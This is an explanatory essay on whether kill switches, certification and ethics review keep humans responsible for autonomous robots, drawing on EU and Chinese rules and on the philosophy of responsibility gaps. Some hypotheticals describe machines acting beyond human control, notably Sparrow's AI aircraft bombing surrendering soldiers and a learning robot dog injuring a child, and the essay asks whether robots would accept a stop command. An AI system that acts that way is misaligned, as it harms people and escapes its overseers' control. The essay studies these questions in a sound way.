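# Kill switches, third-party certification and ethics review boards as means of keeping humans responsible for autonomous robots

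## What the three safeguards are and what being responsible means

An autonomous robot is a machine that can choose and carry out physical actions without a human directing each one. Driverless cars, some armed drones and the newest warehouse robots do this to different degrees. They sometimes hurt people, and nobody gains much by punishing a robot or demanding that it justify itself. Lawmakers and engineers have therefore proposed three safeguards to keep a human responsible for what a robot does: a switch that stops it, a certificate from an outside body, and review by an ethics board. The European Parliament asked for kill switches and ethics committees in a 2017 resolution on robotics.

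People disagree about whether these safeguards keep humans responsible for autonomous robots. Some of the disagreement is about engineering and law, and some arises because people use "responsible" to mean at least four different things.

### When each safeguard acts

Ethics review comes first, before anyone builds a robot or tries it on people. A research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, must approve research before it starts. If a university team wants volunteers to work next to a prototype, the committee reads the plan, asks what could go wrong and whether the volunteers understand the risk, and can withhold approval. Some companies also run their own ethics boards, which have only the powers the company grants them.

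Certification comes before sale. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal safety requirements. The makers of many machines may do it themselves, but other machines need an outside body, which in the European Union is a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the American company Agility Robotics expects its new warehouse humanoid, Digit 5, to carry a CE mark, with which a maker declares that a product meets EU requirements. A buyer cannot tell from the mark alone whether an outside body examined the machine.

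Assessors of two-legged robots also lack a finished standard. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers machines that must actively balance and is still a committee draft. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that ISO expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Agility plans to have its Digit 5 robot on general sale by the end of 2027.

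The kill switch is the last of the three safeguards to act, and it acts while the robot is running. It is any means by which a person can stop a robot, either on the machine or remotely. The best-known kind is the emergency stop, a manual device that overrides the machine's other functions until someone resets it. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists an emergency stop button among the features of an earlier version of Digit, along with a safety controller that meets performance level d, the second-highest of five grades for how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. Certification overlaps with the kill switch because an assessor will want to know whether the stop works.

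When a safeguard acts later, people can know more about the particular danger but have less time to use that knowledge. An ethics review board may have weeks to think about a robot that does not exist yet. A certifier examines a finished model, usually without seeing every building where copies of it will work. The person holding the kill switch sees the actual robot and the worker next to it, but may have less than a second to act.

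### Four senses of "responsible"

Causing a harm is different from being responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. Similarly, a robot that knocks somebody over has caused the injury, but we cannot tell from that alone which human should answer for it.

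*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides responsibility into four forms. It separates answering to other people in general from answering to the public, and treats legal liability as an aspect of blame. For robots at work, it is more useful to combine the two kinds of answering and treat legal liability separately, which gives the following four senses.

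A duty to prevent harm is forward-looking. People have it because of their job or position, whether or not anything ever goes wrong. For example, Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of workplace rules, requires users or managers to analyse the hazards with the operators and get approval for a risk assessment before work starts with a new robot or a new robot task. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways of failing in such a duty. An engineer may not realise that she has it, or she may know but lack the training to fulfil it or the strength to resist pressure from her superiors.

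Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened. It can exist without blame, as when a colleague asks why you did something because they want to understand. Its public form is stricter. Under Mark Bovens's definition, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt, a person must explain their conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge them, and they may face consequences. Software can weaken answerability even when everyone is willing to talk. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell the patient why the program reached its result.

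To blame someone is to hold them responsible for a past wrong that they did without a good excuse. This is the most demanding of the moral senses of responsibility, and much of the philosophical argument about robots concerns it.

Legal liability is a duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. It often follows blame, but strict liability requires no proof of fault, so a company can owe an injured person money even if nobody in it did anything wrong.

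*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) compares two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars ran into a bus in California, and Google wrote that it clearly bore "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Yet both companies promised to improve their equipment. Tesla thus accepted responsibility in the sense of a duty to prevent future crashes, while refusing liability, and perhaps blame, for the one that had happened.

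### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions a person must meet to deserve blame. The first is control, which means the person was free to act otherwise, or at least that the action was up to them. The second is knowledge, which means they were aware of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both conditions in Aristotle's account of voluntary action.

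The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates how they work with a simple example. John presses a button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had control, since he could have left the button alone. Whether he deserves blame then depends on whether he knew that the button started the treadmill, that Mary was on it, that she might get hurt, that pressing it was wrong, and that he had an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. On most accounts, he loses that excuse if he walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill" or threw away the instruction booklet, because then he is to blame for his own ignorance. Many philosophers therefore require only reasonable foreseeability, meaning that John could and should have seen the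 danger.

A conventional industrial robot is fairly similar to the treadmill. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death in March 2018. An employee adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment. The employee watched the three robots complete two cycles without incident, entered the space of one of them during the third, and died when it came down. The robots seem to have been repeating a routine that both people understood, but the operator may not have foreseen what the employee would do.

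### Why autonomy strains both conditions

Remote-controlled robots are the least autonomous, because a person decides every movement. The ISO draft excludes robots whose speed and direction depend solely on an operator. Welding and palletising robots are more autonomous. Mint calls them "deterministic" because they follow fixed rules and produce a constant result. It contrasts them with humanoids that do several jobs, which it calls "probabilistic" because their software works by statistical likelihood.

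Nyholm sorts the higher degrees of agency by what the machine can do within some limited domain. A basic agent pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, like an imaginary robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket. A principled agent also obeys rules about what it may and may not do. A supervised agent does all this under an authority who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and respond by defending or changing its conduct. A warehouse humanoid with a stop button counts as a supervised agent, at least as long as someone is actually supervising it.

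Now suppose that the button on John's wall starts a humanoid robot whose software has learned from data how to carry boxes. The robot chooses its own movements faster than John can review them, so he has less control over it than he had over the treadmill. He also knows less about what it will do, since nobody can predict exactly how it will respond to an arrangement of people and boxes that it has never met before. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that new data may change how such a system performs, and that even its designers may be unable to follow its reasoning. Many people and organizations also contribute to such a system. In their example of an automated car, these include the driver, the car maker, software suppliers, other drivers through their data, standards bodies, regulators and the agency that licenses drivers. Each of them might have a legitimate excuse. The philosopher Andreas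 Matthias concluded in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no human meets the conditions for it.

Others think this asks for too much control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, compares the user of a robot to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had lost control of the car, but most people would still hold him responsible because he knew the risk and drove anyway. Nyholm similarly argues that someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm can hardly use its unpredictability as an excuse.

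The epilepsy example can be read as moving control to an earlier moment, since the driver could have stayed at home. On either reading, the decision that matters is the one to let the robot work near people, and the dispute shifts to what the person making that decision could foresee. Philosophers disagree about whether that person must foresee the specific kind of harm that occurred or only that someone might get hurt. Under the looser standard, almost anyone who puts a heavy robot among people has foreseen enough to deserve blame, while far fewer have under the stricter one. Even according to the handbook chapter, a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

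### A humanoid strikes a worker

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse company rents a humanoid robot from its manufacturer to carry boxes from shelves to a conveyor. An ethics board approved a trial in which volunteers worked beside the prototype, an outside body later certified the model, and a supervisor on the warehouse floor carries a stop button. One afternoon, while holding a box, the robot turns in a way that nobody there has seen before. The box hits a passing worker and breaks her shoulder before the supervisor presses the button.

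Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. One reason may be that few people have been near a working one. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* states that every humanoid the company had deployed worked behind physical barriers. More people will soon work near humanoids. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported the launch of Digit 5 in September 2026, and techAU gives its weight as 129 kilograms and its maximum load as 22.7 kilograms. When someone comes too close, a separate safety controller is supposed to make it move around them, stop or sit down. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Apptronik, another maker, has signed an agreement with the logistics company GXO that could put up to 1,000 humanoids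 in warehouses over four years if trials starting in 2027 succeed.

Who, then, might answer for the broken shoulder?

The supervisor comes to mind first because she held the button. She had a duty to watch and intervene, and she can be asked what she saw. But she deserves blame only if she could have recognised the turn as dangerous and had time to press the button.

The warehouse operator set the working procedures, trained the supervisor and decided that the robot would share an aisle with people. The operator therefore has a broader duty to prevent harm than the supervisor does, and may be liable as the worker's employer. It deserves blame if it ignored warnings or gave the supervisor more to watch than one person can handle.

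The manufacturer is the party most likely to be able to explain why the robot turned, so answerability fits it best. It also had a duty to design out foreseeable dangers, and it may be liable if the robot was defective. Blame would require something more, such as a fault that its engineers knew about and did not fix.

The certifier examined the robot model, possibly years earlier, but never saw this aisle. It had a duty to test competently, and it should be able to say what it tested and what it left out. Whether it owes the worker money depends on the legal system and how careless it was.

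The ethics board is the least connected to the accident. Its main responsibility was to ask about dangers before the volunteer trial, and it can still explain why it approved it. The board can hardly be blamed or held liable for the accident unless it overlooked a danger in the trial that was plainly also present in the warehouse.

Several of these parties may share the fault. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. The handbook chapter uses the disaster to distinguish two problems. One is working out each person's share of the blame when several people are culpable, as in the ferry disaster. The other is a true responsibility gap, in which nobody is culpable. An investigator at the warehouse may not know at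 first which problem she faces.

### Three views and five questions

Some people think the safeguards keep humans responsible, because someone always approved the robot, certified it or could have stopped it, and that person must explain what happened. Others reply that the safeguards leave nobody to blame, or put the blame on someone, like the supervisor, who had very little control. A third group would rather use liability law to settle who is answerable, so that the injured worker gets compensation without anyone having to find a culprit.

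These views part over five questions:

1. Does stopping a robot make it safe, when a two-legged machine may fall on someone once it loses power?
2. Will a person use the switch in time, and will the robot accept it?
3. What does an outside certificate show about a robot that meets situations nobody tested, and who answers if the certificate was wrong?
4. Can an ethics board stop a robot that its makers want to build or sell?
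5. Whom do ordinary people, courts and accident investigators hold responsible when a robot has hurt someone?

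## The case that the safeguards keep a human answerable

The claim that the safeguards work is easiest to defend if it is about answerability rather than blame. Someone can owe the injured warehouse worker an explanation even if they did not foresee the robot's turn. Matthias's responsibility gap is a lack of people to blame, so it could exist in the warehouse even if several people were still answerable.

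### How the safeguards work together

A kill switch gives a supervisor control over whether a robot keeps running, so letting it run is her choice even though she doesn't choose each of its movements. If the robot starts behaving oddly at ten o'clock and hurts someone at eleven, her employer can ask why she let it run for an hour. That question would make little sense if she had no way to stop it.

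Certification gives makers and operators knowledge of a robot's risks. Before an assessor can approve a robot, somebody has to write down what it is for, which hazards the maker considered and how the maker tested it. A manufacturer with such a file cannot easily claim that it never thought about people walking past. A warehouse operator that ignores a limit in the instructions can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

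Ethics review forces someone to make a decision. Without it, a risky project can proceed because nobody objects, and afterwards nobody remembers having agreed to it. When review is compulsory, the project cannot proceed until a committee approves it on a particular date, and the committee's members can later explain what they knew at the time.

With all three safeguards in place, there is someone to question about each stage. In the warehouse accident, those people would include the head of the ethics board, the engineer who signed the safety file, the assessor, the manager who opened the aisle to the robot, and the supervisor. None of them has to explain the whole accident. Even if the manufacturer can say only that its software responded badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of boxes, the manager can still explain why people were walking there.

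Defenders can add that the safeguards affect what people do before an accident. An engineer who knows she will have to justify her signature has a reason to withhold it. This only helps if she is free to refuse, and the same is true of everyone else named as responsible. A supervisor who had half a second to react can give an honest account of what happened, but the injured worker will learn little from it. The argument is therefore most convincing where the named person had real power over the decision and enough time to use it.

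### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

The fullest statement of this view is the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. It passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary. The non-binding resolution asked the European Commission, which is normally the only body that can propose EU laws, to propose a directive on robots and civil law.

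Members thought that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool of its maker, owner or user. They feared that when a robot made its own decisions, existing law would not establish who had to pay for the damage. Yet they considered it essential to guarantee human control over intelligent machines "at all times". They held that even Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, must be directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots. Their reason was that nobody can convert those laws into machine code.

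Parliament said little about certification. It wanted robots to need testing, certification and market approval in only one member state, with effective market surveillance, mainly to keep the EU's internal market from fragmenting. It relied more on records to provide knowledge. It said advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions, and that investigators should have access to source code, input data and construction details after an accident. It also wanted an EU register for those categories of advanced robots that needed one.

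### The Charter on Robotics

The Charter on Robotics in the resolution's annex consists of a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Under the engineers' code, "humans, not robots" are the responsible agents. Engineers should remain accountable for robots' effects on society, the environment and human health, including those on future generations, and should promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. Funders of robotics research should ask for a risk assessment with each proposal.

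The designers' licence contains the more concrete safeguards. Designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". An obvious switch helps a passer-by who has never seen the robot and needs to find the switch quickly. Under the qualification about design objectives, a designer might argue that a surgical robot should finish withdrawing an instrument before it halts. But the Charter does not define "reasonable", so a designer could also use the phrase to justify omitting a switch merely because it is inconvenient to provide.

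Designers should also make sure that others can trace and reconstruct the steps in the robot's decisions. They should develop tracing tools while they are designing the robot, with explanations suited to experts, operators and users. The Charter accepts that these explanations may be limited. Even so, answerability is only worth having with traceability. If a manufacturer has kept no record of what its robot detected before the turn, its engineers may be unable to give useful answers even if they are willing to try.

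A research ethics committee should give a "positive opinion" before the designer tries a robot under real-world conditions or involves people in its development. The Charter's code for these committees calls for independent and competent reviewers. In the warehouse case, the volunteer trial would have needed the ethics board's explicit approval to go ahead.

The Charter's safeguards are all advisory. The engineers' code is expressly voluntary. Every item in the designers' licence begins with "You should", and the Charter names no authority that could issue or revoke the licence. A designer who left out the kill switch would face no penalty under the Charter. The Charter therefore shows what the safeguards might look like if people followed it, but gives no evidence that they would.

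### Who answers for a robot that learns

In paragraph 56 of the resolution, the European Parliament thought that each person's share of liability should be proportional to the instructions they gave the robot and to the robot's degree of autonomy. It thought a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's capacity to learn or act autonomously and with the length of its training.

On Matthias's account, human responsibility shrinks as a robot learns to act for itself. Under paragraph 56, much of that responsibility moves to the trainer instead. Someone who programs every movement of a welding arm has a large share of the responsibility for what it does, because the instructions are so detailed. A warehouse supervisor who tells a humanoid to clear a shelf gives it very few instructions, so she would have a small share and the trainer a large one.

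This division makes sense because the trainer chooses the examples the robot learns from, decides when it performs well enough, and probably knows more than anyone else about how it tends to fail. Making the trainer answer for the results also gives them a reason to keep testing.

The rule is less clear for a robot that keeps learning after delivery. Parliament warned against confusing the skills a robot gets from training with those that depend strictly on its ability to teach itself. If the humanoid learned its dangerous turn from its own experience in the warehouse, its trainer could object that nobody had taught it to turn that way. One reply is that the trainer chose to release a robot that would keep learning, but whether this is enough for blame depends on how specifically the trainer had to foresee the harm.

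Paragraph 56 also applies only "once the parties bearing the ultimate responsibility have been identified", so it helps a court divide responsibility among those people more than it helps the court find them. Even the trainer may be hard to identify, since a software supplier could train the robot first, the manufacturer could adapt it and the customer could add examples from its own building. Parliament insisted that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage", though it also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons".

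The Commission never proposed the directive on robotics that Parliament had requested. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act and a new Machinery Regulation, both of which became law. In 2022 it proposed a directive on liability for AI, but later withdrew it. The two laws that passed require a kill switch and some of the traceability the Charter called for. Neither requires designers to get an ethics committee's opinion before testing a robot.

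### What became binding in the European Union

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to fit most machines with at least one emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. It must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating further risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Releasing it must not restart the machine. The requirement does not cover hand-held machines or machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. Manufacturers may use the emergency stop only as a back-up to other protective measures.

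It also has a clause on supervising autonomous mobile machinery, which would probably cover a humanoid that walks around a warehouse. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor information about it. The supervisor can use this function to stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while she can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The information must give her a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert her to danger that requires her to intervene. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

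That last requirement comes closest to guaranteeing that a human is in charge while the robot is running, but it does not guarantee that anyone is looking at the screen. The Regulation defines autonomous operation as operation without an operator's constant involvement, so the supervisor may be doing something else until an alert arrives. In the warehouse, the robot could have warned her only if it detected that its turn was dangerous. If it did not, she can truthfully say that she received no warning, and investigators would have to ask the manufacturer how it had decided what should trigger one.

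The manufacturer may have some records that help it answer. For machines whose behaviour can evolve, the Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. A log of safety software installed after sale must cover five years. Both records are meant to show a national authority that the machine meets the requirements. This part of the Regulation therefore makes the manufacturer answerable to a regulator, but it does not itself give an injured worker, who might want an explanation, a right to see the records.

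Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. They must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

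The strength of Article 14 is that its description of oversight includes knowing when to press the stop button, as well as having one. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gives the job to an untrained temporary worker would therefore have to explain that decision, whatever the worker did with the button.

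The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, delayed these duties. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct application. Robots that count as machinery are to follow the Machinery Regulation instead, and the Commission can add requirements for AI to it. For the warehouse humanoid, Article 14 is therefore more a model for future rules than a duty its manufacturer will soon face. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 does not require a stop button on an armed robot built only for an army.

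### China's proposed standards for humanoids

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) announced plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), inviting comments from 3 to 9 December. The ministry was asking whether to draw up the standards, so manufacturers did not yet have finished requirements to follow. According to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), drafters have 18 months to write the ethics standard, possibly until the middle of 2028.

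One of the nine standards covers ethical design. The other eight, listed by Stan (2026) in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, cover hardware (including the charger, electromagnetic compatibility, and mechanical and electrical safety), data recording, the protection of sensitive personal data, cryptography and the management of the machine as a whole. The ethics standard is aimed at humanoids that work closely with people, for example in childcare or in homes for the elderly. It would require them to keep making clear that they are robots whenever they are running, and to get the user's explicit agreement before any intimate physical contact.

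The ethics standard would also require a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. This would stop behaviour such as simulated affection, but the robot could presumably go on walking and lifting, so the control would not have helped the worker in the warehouse. A button that stops the robot's movement fits more naturally under electrical or mechanical safety.

The provisions on tracing responsibility are more relevant to the warehouse. Zhou and Zhang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that the plan is to tie each humanoid to a unique code that nobody can alter. According to Stan, the purpose is to trace any ethics incident back to whoever is responsible. The standard would also define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory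 ethics standard* (2026). Separating developers from manufacturers makes sense when one company writes the software and another builds the body. Because regulators would have duties too, an investigator could ask whether they had fulfilled them.

China has already tried giving robots identity codes. Its 29-digit code for humanoids uses two digits for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot, according to World Journal's *中國2.8萬台機器人拿到身分證 出事能迅速追溯責任*. One reason Yu Xiuming, deputy head of a Chinese institute for electronics standards, gave for the system was that it was unclear how responsibility was divided in human-robot interaction, software upgrades and the handling of accidents. By May 2026, more than 28,000 humanoids from over 100 companies had codes.

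MIIT now wants to extend the idea to every kind of robot, including industrial arms. Its draft rules, published on 6 November 2026, would give each robot that leaves a factory its own code, according to ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026). The national standard for the code's format is voluntary, but ITHome points out that it becomes binding in practice once an official regulation refers to it. The Charter's voluntary code for engineers might have gained force in the same way if the Commission had written it into a directive.

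A code solves a fairly narrow problem. If a warehouse has 20 identical humanoids and one of them injures somebody, the code shows which robot did it and which company made it. It does not show who was supervising the robot, which software version it was running or why it turned. Software upgrades are a particular difficulty because the code stays the same while the robot's behaviour changes. The planned standard on data recording could fill some of these gaps, depending on what manufacturers must record and who may read it.

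Technical standards can also make people easier to question by providing a figure to compare with the robot's behaviour. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They include a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second when a robot approaches a person, about half an adult's strolling speed, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). If a robot hit someone while moving at twice that speed, its operator could be asked to explain why it exceeded the recommended maximum.

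UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, three Chinese makers of humanoid robots, are helping to write the ethics standard alongside public bodies and universities, ABC Color reports. The manufacturers know better than most people what a robot can record and how it fails. They also have an interest in keeping their own duties light, and any responsibility the standard takes off manufacturers may fall to the operator or to nobody.

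## The case that they leave nobody, or the wrong person, to blame

Identity codes and lists of duties help an investigator find people to question, but none of those people may deserve blame. Some critics argue that nobody deserves blame for what a sufficiently autonomous robot does, whatever kill switches or certificates it has. Others argue that people will blame somebody anyway, usually whoever was closest to the robot.

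### The responsibility gap

The argument that nobody deserves blame has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody who makes, sells or uses a learning robot can control or foresee everything it does.
3. A robot cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, a learning robot can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

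The argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), which begins with instruction manuals. By describing what a machine will do, the manufacturer hands control of it to the operator, who accepts responsibility by using it as described. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to do that. Sometimes neither is at fault. For example, a technician on Earth doesn't deserve blame for losing a Mars vehicle by steering it into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

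No manual can describe what a machine will learn after delivery. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts the way it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. Neither the programmers nor the parents told it to gallop. He adds that a machine that learns by trial and error while it works must make some errors, so its maker cannot remove them all without removing the learning.

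If Matthias is right, the safeguards do little to give people control over the robot or knowledge of what it will do. He thinks a human cannot supervise a machine that has better information than she does or works too fast for her, and a stop button would not change that. A certificate describes the robot as it was when the assessor tested it, so it may not cover behaviour the robot learned later, such as galloping.

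The second premise combines two problems. A robot may change after delivery, or it may stay the same but be too complicated for anyone to predict. A manufacturer can solve the first problem by freezing the software, so that the robot it tests behaves like the ones it sells. The second problem would remain, but testing could show roughly how often the robot does something unexpected.

Matthias says in a footnote that statistics of this kind are no use for deciding who is responsible, because they cannot guarantee that a particular machine will not err. This is the weakest step in his argument. Someone who puts a robot among people knowing it will occasionally hit one could deserve blame even if they cannot predict when it will do so, like the driver with epilepsy. Matthias comes close to accepting this in another footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive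 lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers.

He has since put more emphasis on power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That complaint is partly about people who are to blame but whom nobody can hold to account, which is a different problem from having nobody to blame.

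### Programmer, commander or machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombing enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human had done this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime.

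If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. If the weapon also learns from experience, Sparrow thinks blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer's orders for the mission influenced the machine's choice of target but did not determine it. Sparrow concludes that docking the machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise treats the capacity to be affected by other people's reactions as necessary for responsibility.

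Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but don't understand enough to be fully responsible for what they do. He expects the weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future.

His conclusion that armies should not use these weapons also depends on the premise that it is wrong to use a weapon if typically nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He bases this premise on respect for the enemy. He says that we treat people like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

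The word "typically" matters because Sparrow accepts that wars include some accidents for which nobody is responsible. The gap argument shows at most that autonomous weapons can cause deaths for which nobody is responsible, so he also needs to show that this would be normal for them. His conclusion is also harder to apply to warehouse robots, because we already allow machines that sometimes cause accidents through nobody's fault. Matthias notes that society spreads the cost of these accidents through taxes and insurance.

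Sparrow agrees that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid his problem for a while, but he doubts the requirement would last. Air combat may become too fast for people, an enemy can jam the radio link, and once one army removes the human from the decision, others will have a strong incentive to do the same. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer that has labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile. These are predictions about incentives, which a treaty that armies obeyed could change. Still, human supervision could also weaken in warehouses, where there is no enemy, because one supervisor for 20 robots costs less than one for each.

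### Whoever uses the robot accepts the risk

An officer who orders an artillery strike knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and people hold him responsible if they do. The natural reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that anyone who knowingly sends out an unpredictable robot accepts the risk in the same way. According to Sparrow, the armed forces prefer to treat existing autonomous weapons this way.

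Sparrow objects that a weapon that chooses its own targets is more than an inaccurate gun. But he also says that the comparison with artillery may be close enough if "autonomous" only means that nobody can always predict what the weapon will do. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Neha Jain. A robot has strong autonomy if it acts for its own reasons and in light of its own experience, and emergent autonomy if its behaviour depends on sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. The warehouse humanoid fits the second description better, so Sparrow's objection to blaming the commander has much less force as an objection to blaming the person who decided to use the humanoid.

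The reply leaves some questions open, including how much risk the person must have noticed. In criminal law, people are reckless if they recognise a substantial risk and disregard it, but Danaher points out that a military commander may call a risk normal when a civilian would call it substantial. Someone can also be negligent by failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. It is hard to say what a reasonable commander would have foreseen if no robot had done anything similar before. Courts could make it easy to convict commanders, but Danaher warns that this might deter armies from developing weapons with real benefits.

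Another problem is that accepting a risk is not always wrong. Suppose the warehouse operator bought a certified robot, followed the instructions, trained the supervisor and had no reports of strange turns. The operator knew that accidents were possible, but so does every careful driver. The safeguards may also help the operator avoid blame, since a certificate and an ethics board's approval are evidence that it took care. If it did take care, the injured worker may have nobody to blame.

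Blame also has to be in proportion. A commander who accepted that a weapon might miss by 50 metres has not obviously accepted that it might massacre prisoners. We could blame him only for taking a risk, but then nobody would receive the full blame that a human killer would have deserved.

### The person nearest the machine

The argument that the wrong person gets the blame can also be set out in steps:

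1. The people who design and buy an automated system give an operator the job of stepping in when it fails.
2. The operator often lacks the information, time or practice to do this well.
3. After an accident, other people blame the operator for not stepping in properly.
4. Therefore, operators often take blame that belongs at least partly to the people who designed and bought the system.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such an operator a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the cases *Moral Crumple Zones* describes, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

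Her aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves, with no automatic protection against stalling. One of them pulled back on his control stick, which raised the nose and stalled the plane. Another pushed forward, but the sticks gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

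French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem on this model and had started replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks certification encouraged this way of seeing the crash. Under US standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The certificate covers only the autopilot, and no certificate covers the handover to the pilot. So when the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still worked as certified, and the pilot seems to be the only part of the system that failed. A federal rule also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. *Praise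 the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of autopilots and cruise control, found that people kept focusing on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Elish cites research showing that pilots pay less attention as automation increases and that their skills fade without use. But Flight 447 is a complicated example, because the pilots may have deserved some of the blame. Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover from the stall and that doing so at that height should have been fairly simple.

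Her other main case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, is clearer in this respect. The operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they believed there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors.

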